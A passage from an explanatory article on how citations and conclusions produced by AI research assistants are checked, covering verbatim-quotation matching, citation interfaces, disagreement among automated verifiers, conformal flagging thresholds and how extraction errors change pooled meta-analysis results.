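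Readers of a systematic review assume that its conclusion depends on the included studies, so that different results would have led to a different conclusion. If the model took the conclusion from older textbooks and then found papers to match, each citation may be accurate even though the studies did not affect the conclusion. Advice to put babies to sleep on their front continued for years after the evidence had turned against it, and a model trained on that advice could have repeated it with supporting references. Checking each citation would not reveal this problem, but changing the results of the included studies and rerunning the synthesis would, because the conclusion would stay the same.

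## Quotations and page references that a program can check

A reader who follows a PMID to the right paper still has to find the sentence that supports the claim. Some systems therefore make the model copy that sentence word for word, and an ordinary program then searches the paper for it. This is the strictest link in use, because the program can confirm it without relying on a language model's judgement. However, the program confirms only that the words are in the paper, and a claim can easily go beyond what the quoted words support.

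### How the search works

A full check has five steps:

1. Fix a copy. The system saves the exact file that the model will read, ideally with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does.
2. Normalise the text. A program extracts the text and removes differences that do not affect the meaning, such as line breaks. It treats the quotation in the same way.
3. Search. The program looks for the quotation as one unbroken string.
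4. Store the position. With a page number or a range of characters, an interface can open the paper and highlight the passage.
5. Reject the claim if nothing matches, or return it to the model or a person.

*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for systematic reviews that follows most of these steps. For each field in an evidence table, the model supplies a value, an excerpt and a page number. A program searches the paper for the excerpts and labels the field "verified" if it finds at least one. Otherwise the field stays in the table as "unverified".

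The label "verified" overstates what this check establishes. A field that lists four public health measures gets the label even if the excerpt mentions only quarantine. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that finding an excerpt does not establish that it supports the value. In a test on papers about epidemics, only about half of the measures that ReviewPilot listed matched the experts' annotations.

Normalisation rules can greatly change how many quotations pass. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ignored capitalisation, dash and quotation mark styles, and reference numbers, and they accepted quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. Under these rules, 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed, but only 44.8% matched their source character for character. For Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, the figures were 100.0% and 99.5%.

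### Interfaces that copy the passage themselves

A model can also misquote a passage when retyping it. To avoid this, the model can give only the passage's location, and a program can copy the text from there. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, traces the idea to Matt Yeung, who called it deterministic quoting.

Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a Claude feature, describes one such interface, which splits each document into sentences. Claude writes its answer with coded references to the document, and the interface converts each reference into the cited text and its position. The position is a character range for plain text and a page range for a PDF. Developers who want other units, such as table rows, can divide the document into blocks themselves.

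In May 2026 the documentation stated that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This guarantee rules out invented passages, but a valid pointer can still lead to an irrelevant sentence. The November version describes the results as "the exact passages that support each claim" but does not report how often they do.

The interface may also return a claim without a citation. Anthropic tells developers who extract data to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because the interface guarantees neither. Anthropic also warns that prompting for JSON alone, the format M-Reason's agents use, may produce few or no citations.

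Some other companies' interfaces return positions in the answer rather than in the source. An OpenAI file citation contains the file's name and ID and the citation's position in the answer. The start and end positions in Google Cloud's *Annotation* also mark a stretch of the answer. These positions show which sentence a source is attached to, but an auditor still has to find the supporting passage in the source.

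### Where matching breaks down

Text extraction often flattens tables into a run of words and numbers, so a quotation such as "12.4 (9.8–15.1)" may match the source exactly without showing which treatment or outcome the numbers describe. Numbers inside a figure are usually part of an image, so a text search cannot find them. Claude's citation feature does not cover images, or scanned PDFs that contain no extractable text.

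Software that converts scans into text makes mistakes. A reviewer for *TASCopilot* (2026), a research assistant for neutron physics, checked 60 extracted records and found one in which the value was correct but the quoted source had a colon instead of a decimal point. If the same thing happened to an odds ratio of 2.93, a program checking quotations against the converted text would accept "2:93" and reject "2.93".

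The check can also go wrong when a paper has more than one version. If the authors reworded a sentence between the preprint and the journal article, a quotation from one will not match the other. This mismatch is useful because it shows the auditor that the model read a different text. But if the journal later corrects a number in the quoted sentence, the check will miss the change because the quotation still matches the saved copy.

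Some correct values do not appear in the paper. If 30 of 120 patients relapsed, a table can correctly list 25% even if the paper reports only the counts. *EviSearch*, which fills in tables from clinical trial reports, highlights the evidence for each value on the page. For 73% of numeric values, the highlighted area contained every number in the value, and for another 9% it contained some of them. The other 18% were not printed on the cited page. For a calculated value, the system should store the original numbers and the arithmetic.

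Finally, the system has to obtain the paper. In a biomedical case study, ReviewPilot kept 1,705 records after screening but could not retrieve the full report for 336 of them, about one in five.

### What a quotation requirement changes

Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work*, tested how requiring quotations affects a model's answers. They gave models the titles and abstracts of 200 randomised cancer trials from six major journals. The models had to decide whether each trial admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread), both or neither, or answer that the abstract was unclear. Human annotators had determined the correct answers with help from the full papers.

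Each model labelled every abstract three times without a quotation and three times with one. A quotation was valid if it appeared in the abstract as an unbroken string, ignoring differences in spacing. Three language models then judged whether each quotation supported its label. The results in per cent were:

| Model | Runs with a usable label, no quotation required | Runs with a usable label, quotation required | Runs with a valid quotation | Predictions judged supported |
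|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 73.8–78.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 48.0–59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 91.2 | 67.2–73.5 |

The range of 83.3% to 91.2% for valid quotations understates how accurately the models copied, because the total includes runs in which a model answered "unclear" and did not have to quote anything. Of the quotations the models gave, between 96% and 99% were valid. GPT-5.2 abstained most often, so it had the lowest figure in the table even though it had the highest share of valid quotations among those it gave.

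The requirement reduced the share of usable labels by 1.5 to 5.5 percentage points. All three models abstained more often, and Gemini also produced more badly formed answers. Some of the abstentions were probably right, since an abstract does not always say who could enrol. Claude's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 72.5%, based on the majority of its three answers. The changes in accuracy for the other two models were not statistically significant.

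Gemini's labels were the most accurate, but it often backed a correct label with a quotation that did not establish it. All three judges rated its quotations the least convincing, though the exact percentages are uncertain because the judges were language models and saw only the label and the quotation.

In this test, the string search caught copying errors but did not help find wrong answers, since discarding answers with invalid quotations hardly changed the accuracy of the rest. For Claude, the F1 score averaged over the four labels was 0.777 before this filter and 0.774 after. Keeping only the answers that a judge considered supported raised the score to between 0.856 and 0.917, depending on the judge. That filter improved the score in eight of the nine pairings of model and judge, but it also left fewer answers.

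A model can also quote an abstract accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion because the abstract is incomplete. The two human annotators initially disagreed on nine trials. In seven of these, the abstract mentioned only metastatic disease, but the full paper showed that patients with localised disease could also enrol.

### Quotations that cover only part of a claim

Zhang and colleagues tested longer answers. Fourteen models answered 222 questions using four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, with a quotation after each claim. A language model then judged whether the quotations alone supported every point in the claim. It agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases. These are the results for five of the models, as percentages of all their claims:

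| Model | Has a verbatim quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Whole claim supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Claude Opus 5 almost never misquoted its sources, but its quotations fully supported only slightly more than a third of its claims. The most common problem was that the quotation lacked a detail in the claim. For example, one answer included advice to take low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation included the dose and the purpose but not the starting week.

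In a further test, reported in the last column, a language model searched the guideline sections for the missing details. It found wording for most of them, so the low scores mainly reflect quotations that were too short rather than invented advice. But a reader who wants to check the 12 weeks still has to search the guideline.

Zhang and colleagues' original prompt asked for a short passage. When they asked instead for a passage supporting every point, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose from 37.1% to 54.0%. Some of that rise may be chance, since two more runs with the original prompt gave 43.4% and 43.2%. Shorter sentences would probably also help. Among Opus 5's claims with a quotation, the quotation fully supported 59.3% of claims under 25 words but only 28.1% of claims with 35 words or more.

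### A true quotation for a false claim

Missing details are fairly easy to notice because the claim contains something that the quotation does not. A quotation can do more harm when it leaves out a restriction that the claim also leaves out. Suppose the imaginary trial behind the claim that drug D cut relapse by 30% in adults at 12 months reported its results like this:

> At 12 months, relapse did not differ between the groups. In patients with severe disease, drug D reduced relapse by 30% at 6 months.

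A model could support the claim by quoting "drug D reduced relapse by 30%". The program would find those words and store the page, and ReviewPilot's rule would label the value "verified". The quotation is accurate, but it describes a subgroup result, and the trial as a whole found no difference at 12 months.

An ellipsis makes this worse. The edited quotation "At 12 months, … drug D reduced relapse by 30%" states almost exactly the false claim, but it would pass Zhang and colleagues' rules because both fragments are long enough and appear in the right order.

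Ordinary code can catch some of these cases. *An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment* describes a program that flags any gene or pathway identifier that appears in a statement but not in its evidence. A similar check on numbers would flag the "12 months" in the drug D claim if the model gave the short quotation, but not if it used the ellipsis.

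Requiring quotations to be whole sentences would reveal the restriction to severe disease and the 6 months, but not the negative main result, which is in the sentence before. An automated judge given only the claim and the quotation would miss it too. The interface should therefore show the surrounding paragraph and, for a trial, the result for the main outcome.

### Reading the cited page a second time

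EviSearch first defines what each value must describe. Its tables have 133 columns for trials in one type of metastatic prostate cancer. Each column's definition specifies the statistic, patients, treatment group, time point and unit. The 30% result would not fit a column for relapse among all randomised adults at 12 months.

Three agents extract the data. One reads the whole paper, including images of the pages. Another sees only the text of pages it finds by searching. The third extracts every value itself before it can see the other two agents' answers, then chooses the final values. The available tools enforce this order, so it does not depend on the agent following an instruction.

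A separate verifier then reads the text and image of the cited page. It has to answer the column's question before comparing its answer with the proposed value. A verifier that starts with "30%" and finds "30%" on the page may approve the value without noticing which patients it describes.

The verifier reproduced 98.9% of the values. EviSearch keeps the rest but flags them for human review, along with the cells on which its two extraction agents disagree. In a test that instead excluded every value the verifier could not reproduce, 53% of the excluded values were correct.

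The full system was 91.70% accurate, slightly less than the search agent working alone (92.27%), but the extra agents' disagreements helped locate errors. The review queue contained 15.6% of the cells, or about 21 per trial. Roughly a quarter of the queued cells were wrong, and these accounted for 40% of all errors.

Correcting the queued errors would raise accuracy to 95.22%, compared with 93.00% for reviewing the same number of randomly chosen cells. Both figures assume that the reviewer corrects every error in the cells they see. The developers did not test this with real reviewers, and a language model scored the accuracy.

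Both extraction agents left about another 48% of the cells empty. Reviewing these as well would bring accuracy to 98.04%. The last 1.96 points of lost accuracy must come from the remaining 37% of cells, which should be the safest because both agents gave the same answer and the verifier reproduced it. These cells therefore fall about 5% short of a perfect score. Errors in the reference data may explain part of this shortfall. Shared misreadings could explain more, since all three agents and the verifier run on the same model.

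People also make mistakes when they extract data. The EviSearch paper cites an audit of meta-analyses in which the auditors could not reproduce the extracted data for 17% of trials. That figure counts trials, while EviSearch's accuracy is measured by cell. EviSearch's queue figures imply about 14 faulty cells per trial before review, so almost every trial would fail if a single faulty cell counted as failure. But a meta-analysis may need only a few of those 133 values, and the reviewer could check each one against the highlighted passage.

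## How automated checkers score support, and why they disagree

A string search can confirm that a quotation is in a paper, but not that it supports the claim. That judgement usually comes from a verifier, a program that decides whether a given passage supports a given claim. Many published error rates for AI citations, including those from SourceCheckup and CITETRACE, come from verifiers and depend heavily on which verifier the researchers chose.

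### From a report to a score

Like SourceCheckup, most automated checks split the report into claims, fetch the passage cited for each one, run the verifier on each pair, and add up the verdicts.

Mistakes in fetching the cited text can distort support scores as much as mistakes by the verifier. Goo and colleagues warn that giving the verifier only the start of each passage raises the apparent share of unsupported citations severalfold. With their smaller verifiers, they slide a 600-character window along the passage and accept the claim if any window supports it. This finds support anywhere in the passage, but a window can cut off a qualification, as a short quotation can.

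A program can also fetch the wrong text, such as one of the summaries from which PaperQA2 writes its answers. A claim that omits the same information as the summary will then pass. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore scores citations twice, once against the compressed text the model saw and once against the original source. It calls claims that pass only the first test "attribution laundering".

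Language models will rate citations even without seeing any source data. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), three models rated how verifiable clinical texts were, and their ratings agreed no better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of −0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They seemed to be rating how well referenced each text looked. When they were given data on the citations, alpha rose to 0.89. Part of that rise may have come from the question becoming easy, since the data made it obvious when a text had no verifiable citations.

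### Citation recall and citation precision

Adding up the verdicts usually produces citation recall and citation precision, the two measures that OpenScholar's developers combined into citation F1:

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / all sentences

citation precision = citations that count / all citations

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) points out that an answer citing every web page for every statement would have high recall but low precision.

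*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) sets out rules that a program can use to score citations. The program checks all of a sentence's citations together to decide whether they fully support it. A citation counts only if its sentence passes that test and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if it cannot support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it.

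Take four sentences about the imaginary drug D:

| Sentence | Cited sources | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug D reduced relapse at 6 months in severe disease. | Trial A, which reports this | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| In severe disease it reduced relapse but often caused nausea. | Trial A for relapse, study B for nausea | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
| The trial excluded pregnant women. | Trial A, which states this, and chemistry paper C, which does not | Yes | 1 of 2 |
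| Drug D cut relapse by 30% in adults at 12 months. | Trial A, which found 30% in severe disease at 6 months | No | 0 of 1 |

Citation recall is 3/4, or 75%. Citation precision is 4/6, or 67%.

Other scoring rules give different results for the same four sentences. Under MedCite's looser rule, the last citation counts because Trial A supports part of the sentence, so precision rises to 5/6, or 83%. TREC's general track on retrieval-augmented generation gives 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Its judges checked only the first citation in each sentence because of a limited budget, according to *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025). The four sentences then score 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so precision and recall are both 75%. The accurate sentence about nausea and the misleading one about adults each get half a point.

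*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) objects to Gao and colleagues' rules, arguing that not every statement needs a citation and that the precision rule may penalise generous citing too heavily. That rule does allow some redundancy. If two trials each support a sentence on their own, both count, because readers may want several sources for something like medical advice.

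Gao and colleagues used a natural language inference (NLI) model as their verifier, meaning a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. It matched human judgements 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Raw agreement can look high by chance when most answers are the same, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

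Kappa was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision, which is respectable but far from perfect.

A verifier's scores become less trustworthy when a system also uses that verifier to improve its answers. In one test, Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. The automatic score rose from 75.3 to 83.9, while the human score rose from 74.7 to 79.3, about half as much. If a system selects or revises its answers with one verifier, a different verifier, or preferably people, should grade the result.

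### One set of answers, several error rates

Goo and colleagues tested how much citation scores depend on the choice of verifier. They had four open models answer questions that required several papers, using the published prompts of OpenScholar and PaperQA2 and a baseline with no retrieval step of its own. They then scored the citations with five verifiers.

The share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% with the most lenient verifier to about 18% with the strictest. Part of this range comes from differences between the answers, because the 3% is for the baseline and the other two sets of prompts produced rates a few percentage points higher with every verifier. For any one set of answers, the strictest verifier's rate was still three to six times the most lenient one's, which is far too large a gap for comparing rates from different papers.

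The team also tested the verifiers on 208 pairs of claims and passages from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims that experts have labelled:

| Verifier | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| OpenScholar's own citation check | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| RAGAS, a common evaluation tool | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| DeBERTa-NLI, a small inference model | 0.25 | 0.97 |

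Recall here is the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it flags. AttrScore accepts nearly all supported claims, but it also accepts almost half of the unsupported ones. DeBERTa flags nearly every unsupported claim but rejects three quarters of the supported ones.

Most of this difference comes from how much support each verifier requires before it labels a pair supported. Three of the five give a continuous score, and they separate supported pairs from unsupported ones about equally well. Given a random pair of each kind, each of the three scores the supported one higher 87% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o does no better than the small models on this measure. Goo and colleagues chose AttrScore for their own system because it is cheap to run.

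They conclude that the strict verifiers' high error rates consist largely of good citations wrongly rejected. That is probably right, but the table cannot show how many. If DeBERTa had rejected 75% of good citations in the models' answers, it would have flagged at least 75% of all citations, but it flagged at most 18%. It must therefore have accepted good citations far more often in the answers than in SciFact, perhaps because the models' sentences stayed closer to the wording of their sources. A verifier's accuracy on a public test set may be a poor guide to its accuracy on a new system's output.

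### Which citations to flag

Three of the verifiers also judged the same 300 citations from the models' answers. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Pair of verifiers | Flagged by the first | Flagged by the second | Flagged by both | Agreement on supported | Agreement on flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 | 53 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 | 20 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
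| DeBERTa and GPT-4o | 53 | 20 | 11 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Agreement on flagged citations is twice the number of citations flagged by both verifiers, divided by the total number of flags from the two. For AttrScore and GPT-4o, that is 10/33, or 0.30. Agreement on supported citations uses the same formula and is high mainly because all three verifiers mark most citations as supported.

Agreement is low for two reasons. DeBERTa flagged nine of the 13 citations that AttrScore flagged, plus 44 others, so those two differ mostly in strictness. Even if DeBERTa's 53 flags had included all 13, their agreement could not have exceeded 0.39. AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of citations but had only five in common, so they disagree about which citations to flag. The estimates are rough because there were so few flags, and the 95% confidence interval for AttrScore and GPT-4o runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

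Newer models have the same problem. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, gave eight models 624 pairs of claims and citations from a report on general topics, after deliberately corrupting about 60% of the claims. On factual support, the models' F1 scores were too close to tell apart. But the models differed widely in strictness, wrongly rejecting between 18% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 47% (GPT-OSS-120B) of good citations. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy.

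All eight checkers were good at spotting corrupted claims, rejecting about 86% of the subtlest ones and nearly all of the crudest. False alarms are the larger practical problem because most citations in an ordinary report are sound. If 180 of 200 citations were sound and the checkers' false-alarm rates carried over, GPT-5.4-mini would wrongly flag about 33 of them and GPT-OSS-120B about 85.

### Human labels have errors too

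People also disagree about support, so human judgements may not settle such disputes. Thakur and colleagues asked trained assessors and GPT-4o to label 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages as full, partial or no support. The labels matched 56% of the time. An independent person then rechecked a sample of the disagreements. For pairs that the first assessors had judged without seeing GPT-4o's labels, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first assessor 31%. Some assessors had missed supporting text in the middle of a passage, while others seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic.

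When assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, agreement rose to 72%. The label may have helped them find text they would have overlooked, or they may have tended to go along with it. People who audit a verifier's verdicts could defer to them in the same way.

GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors in this study, finding no support in 18% of pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors. On SciFact it was stricter than the experts, rejecting more than half of the claims they considered supported. The two evaluations used different texts, instructions and labels. A description of a GPT-4o verifier is therefore incomplete without the prompt and the scoring rule.

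Automated checkers need more human help to judge individual citations than to compare whole systems. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that an automatic judge ranked systems in much the same order as people did, although its scores on single questions varied. Errors partly cancel out over many citations, but this is little help to someone editing one review, who needs to know which sentences to fix.

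### A bound on missed errors

Goo and colleagues do not try to build a better verifier. They use human labels to set the flagging threshold of an imperfect one so that it misses no more than a chosen share of unsupported citations. The method is called split conformal calibration. Let *a* be the share of unsupported citations that a user is willing to miss:

1. Collect *n* citations that people have judged unsupported, and have the verifier score each one from 0 to 1. A low score means that support is unlikely.
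2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and flag every citation in the new report that scores at or below it.

With n = 99 and a = 0.10, k is 100 × 0.90 = 90, so the 90th lowest score becomes the threshold.

To see why this works, add one new unsupported citation to the 99 known ones. If it is the same kind of error as the others, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The rule catches it if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. In general, the probability is at least k/(n + 1), and rounding up ensures that this is never less than 1 − a. (Ties can only help, since the rule also flags scores equal to the threshold.)

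This argument holds even if the verifier is poor. A poor verifier gives many unsupported citations high scores, which raises the threshold. The rule then flags more good citations too, so the user spends more time reviewing.

The n + 1 matters when labels are scarce. A simpler method would use the score below which 90% of the known errors fall. With 25 known errors, that is roughly the 22nd lowest score, which would catch 22/26 of new errors, or 85%. The formula gives the 24th, which catches 24/26, or 92%. Goo and colleagues got 84.8% and 92.2% in simulations with real scores. The formula also requires at least nine known errors for a 90% catch rate and at least 99 for a 99% catch rate, because with fewer, k would be larger than n.

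The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets one might have collected. For one set of 99, the true catch rate would usually lie between about 83% and 95%. The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of errors missed, which depends on how many there were. A 90% catch rate misses about ten unsupported citations in a collection of reports that has 100, and about 30 in one that has 300.

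### When the real errors are harder

The argument depends on the new errors resembling the known ones. Goo and colleagues set their threshold using QASA, a set of questions about research papers with human-labelled supporting passages. Their "unsupported" examples paired an answer with another passage from the same paper. These pairs are easy to reject, and the verifier gave them an average score of 0.20.

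Real citation errors are often subtler, like the one in the drug D claim. SciFact includes 71 pairs of this harder kind, in which the passage is on topic but does not support the claim. The verifier gave them an average score of 0.50. A threshold that caught 90% of the easy errors caught only 37% of the hard ones (95% confidence interval 26% to 48%). A stricter threshold, set to catch 98% of the easy errors, still caught only 61% of the hard ones.

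Setting the threshold on the hard errors restores the 90% catch rate, but the rule then flags about 46% of all citations in the models' answers. In a review with 200 citations, that means checking about 92 by hand. The original threshold would have flagged about seven with OpenScholar's prompts or 12 with PaperQA2's. Goo and colleagues consider the hard examples close to a worst case, so most systems should fall between these figures.

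They advise users to recalibrate by labelling at least 200 flagged citations from their own system. If the old threshold flagged those citations, they all score at or below it, so recalibration cannot raise the threshold and will miss any unsupported citations that scored above it. A random sample would avoid this problem but require much more work. If one citation in 20 is unsupported, someone would have to check about 2,000 to find 99 errors.

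### Moving a citation to a better passage

Sometimes a claim is sound but its citation points to the wrong passage. Re-attribution means searching the other passages the model received for one that supports the claim, then moving the citation to it. In an example from Goo and colleagues, a model wrote that certain attacks help identify leaks of sensitive information. The cited passage said only that word embeddings, which represent words as numbers, are trained on potentially sensitive data. A keyword search found another passage that described the attacks and the leaks, and the system moved the citation without changing the sentence.

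They tested several ways of finding the right passage on 1,375 QASA questions:

| Method | Correct passage ranked first |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4, two versions | 74–76% |
| BM25, a standard keyword search | 69% |
| AttrScore's own scores | 58% |
| Qwen 3.6, two versions | 51–52% |
| Random choice | 3% |

BM25, a keyword search method, did as well as the best model when the answer and the passage shared many words. In the quarter of cases with the least overlap, BM25 found the right passage 30% of the time, compared with 53% for the best model. Keyword search also cannot distinguish support from contradiction, so the system runs the verifier again before moving a citation.

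This second check depends on the verifier's accuracy. At its usual threshold, AttrScore accepted almost half of the unsupported pairs in SciFact, so it could easily approve a replacement that is on topic but wrong. In the models' actual answers, most of the truly unsupported claims had no supporting passage anywhere in the input. The system rightly leaves these sentences in place and marks them as unverified, so readers can look for evidence or discount the claims.

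### Small verifiers for biomedicine

General-purpose verifiers may misread medical evidence, and the largest models are expensive to run on millions of citations. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents two three-billion-parameter verifiers, built mainly at the US National Library of Medicine. They score support from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement) and explain each verdict. They are instructed to give a 0 if the article studied different subjects or measured something else, which is the fault in the drug D claim.

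To create the training data, one language model wrote claims based on a million PubMed abstracts, and a search program paired each claim with related articles. Three models then scored the more contentious pairs. The team kept a pair if two of the models gave the same score and the third was within one point, which left 1.5 million examples. On five biomedical test sets, the two trained verifiers averaged 72.8% and 73.2% accuracy. The same small models scored about 51% without this training, and much larger models, including GPT-5, scored between 71.7% and 73.6%.

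Flaws in the tests partly explain why accuracy is only about 73%. Two people reviewed 100 apparent errors from each verifier and judged that 68 and 71 of them were not real mistakes. In most of these cases the verifier's answer was also acceptable, and in a few the claim was too vague to judge. Nobody reviewed the answers marked correct, some of which may be wrong for the same reasons.

Jin and colleagues then applied one of the verifiers to about 57,000 cited statements in clinical guidelines. The verifier flagged about 5% of them as partly or strongly contradicted by the cited source. People reviewed 100 of these and confirmed 32. One guideline stated that exercise before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial it cited had found no lasting benefit in that period. With about two false alarms for every confirmed error, the verifier's results still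 need human review, but it reduced the number of statements to check from 57,000 to about 2,700.

The verifier reads only titles and abstracts, which makes its other results hard to interpret. It found support for 54.2% of the guideline statements, so about 46% would count as unsupported if a neutral verdict meant failure. Jin and colleagues use that rule, and report that 43% to 56% of claims by GPT-4o and GPT-5 lacked support when the models cited in standard reference styles. The models did about as badly as the published guidelines by this measure, probably because much of the evidence was in the full papers, which the verifier did not read. When the models had to cite by PMID alone, the unsupported share rose to 96% for GPT-4o and 86% for GPT-5. Missing full text cannot explain that increase. The PMIDs all belonged to real articles, but most were not the articles the models should have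 cited.

### Support and correctness

A verifier checks whether the cited passage supports the claim, not whether the passage is correct, so even a perfect one would accept a claim that accurately cites the outdated advice to put babies to sleep on their stomachs.

Goo and colleagues tried to show that their verifier checks citations rather than conclusions. They tested it on 843 questions from PubMedQA, whose labels record whether a study's conclusion was yes or no. The verifier's verdicts were almost unrelated to those labels (κ = 0.02), which the team regards as the intended result.

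The experiment is weaker evidence than its near-zero kappa makes it seem, because the low kappa could also mean that AttrScore did badly on these questions. Jin and colleagues used the same kind of question to test support by rewriting each one as a claim and asking whether the abstract supported it. If an abstract's results point clearly to "yes", a good verifier should accept the "yes" claim, so its verdicts should match the labels fairly often.

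## How findings from several studies become one conclusion

A verifier needs a passage to compare with the claim, but the main conclusion of an evidence synthesis often has none. If three trials of the imaginary drug D give different results, no sentence in any of them states what the three show together. Whoever writes the synthesis has to extract a number from each trial, combine the numbers and judge how far to trust the result. The conclusion therefore has a longer trace than an ordinary claim:

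conclusion ← judgement of certainty ← pooled estimate ← extracted values ← passages in the trials

Checks of passage-level support cover only the last link.

### A pooled estimate from three trials

Suppose three trials compare drug D with placebo and report a risk ratio, the risk of relapse with the drug divided by the risk with placebo. A ratio below 1 favours the drug. Meta-analysts usually work with the logarithm of the ratio, because halving and doubling the risk are then equally far from zero. The standard error measures how uncertain each result is, and each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error:

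| Trial | Log risk ratio | Standard error | Weight | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.74 (0.61 to 0.90) |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.10) |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 25 | 1.05 (0.71 to 1.56) |

The inverse-variance estimate is the weighted average:

(100 × −0.30 + 100 × −0.10 + 25 × 0.05) / 225 = −0.172

Its standard error is 1/√225, or 0.067. Converting back from logarithms gives a pooled risk ratio of about 0.84 (0.74 to 0.96), so the report would conclude that drug D reduces relapse.

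Now suppose the model enters trial 2 as 0.10 instead of −0.10. The pooled risk ratio becomes about 0.92 (0.81 to 1.05). The interval now includes 1, so the report would probably conclude that the trials do not establish a benefit, even though every citation still leads to the right trial.

A model can make this mistake without miscopying a digit. If trial 2's ratio is the risk with placebo divided by the risk with the drug, the paper gives it as 1.11. A string search will find "1.11" on the page, and anyone who recalculates the average from the extracted table will get 0.92 again. To find the error, someone has to check which group's risk was divided by the other's. EviSearch's column definitions help with this by fixing the statistic and the treatment group before extraction.

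The choice of statistical method can also change the conclusion, even when every value is right. The calculation above assumes that the drug has the same true effect in all three trials. A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary, and a common version (DerSimonian–Laird) gives 0.85 (0.71 to 1.02) for the correct data. Both methods are defensible, so reviewers choose one in the protocol. An auditor needs to know which method the system used and should preferably have the code.

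Some developers now test how much extraction errors affect the final conclusion. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) runs the same kind of regression as a reference study on data that models extracted from crop research, to see whether the finding holds. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) compares both individual effect sizes and standard errors and the pooled result with those in a published meta-analysis. Checking the individual values as well as the pooled result is sensible because two extraction errors can cancel out and leave a pooled result that looks correct.

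### Counting one cohort twice

The formula treats every row as separate evidence. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026), a test set built from 422 published meta-analyses, distinguishes a study from the articles that report it, because one study may have several articles. For example, a Cochrane review of cholera vaccines included five trials reported in 12 records.

Suppose trial 1 has a main paper and a later paper about the same patients, and the model enters both. The pooled risk ratio becomes 0.81 (0.73 to 0.90). The drug looks more effective and the estimate more precise, although nobody has studied any additional patients.

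Two papers about the same patients have different PMIDs, so removing duplicate PMIDs does not prevent double counting. A program can group papers by trial registration number, but many observational studies have no such number, so someone has to compare their hospitals, recruitment dates and patient numbers. A model can also double count by citing a meta-analysis alongside a trial it already includes. Three sources that seem to agree may then rest largely on one group of patients, so the record should list which articles belong to which study.

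### Rating certainty with GRADE

Reviewers commonly use a system called GRADE to rate their certainty in each result as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials usually starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, signs that studies went unpublished, or evidence that fits the question only indirectly, for example because the patients differed. They can raise it, for instance, when an effect is very large.

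For drug D, reviewers might lower the rating to moderate because the trials disagree, and write that the drug "probably" reduces relapse. None of the three papers can support the word "probably", because it describes the evidence as a whole. To check it, an auditor needs the rating and the reason for each reduction.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that all the models tested rated the strength of evidence in papers on microbes and cancer similarly to experts. Models have done worse when asked to match the conclusions of whole reviews.

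### Giving models the reviewers' own studies

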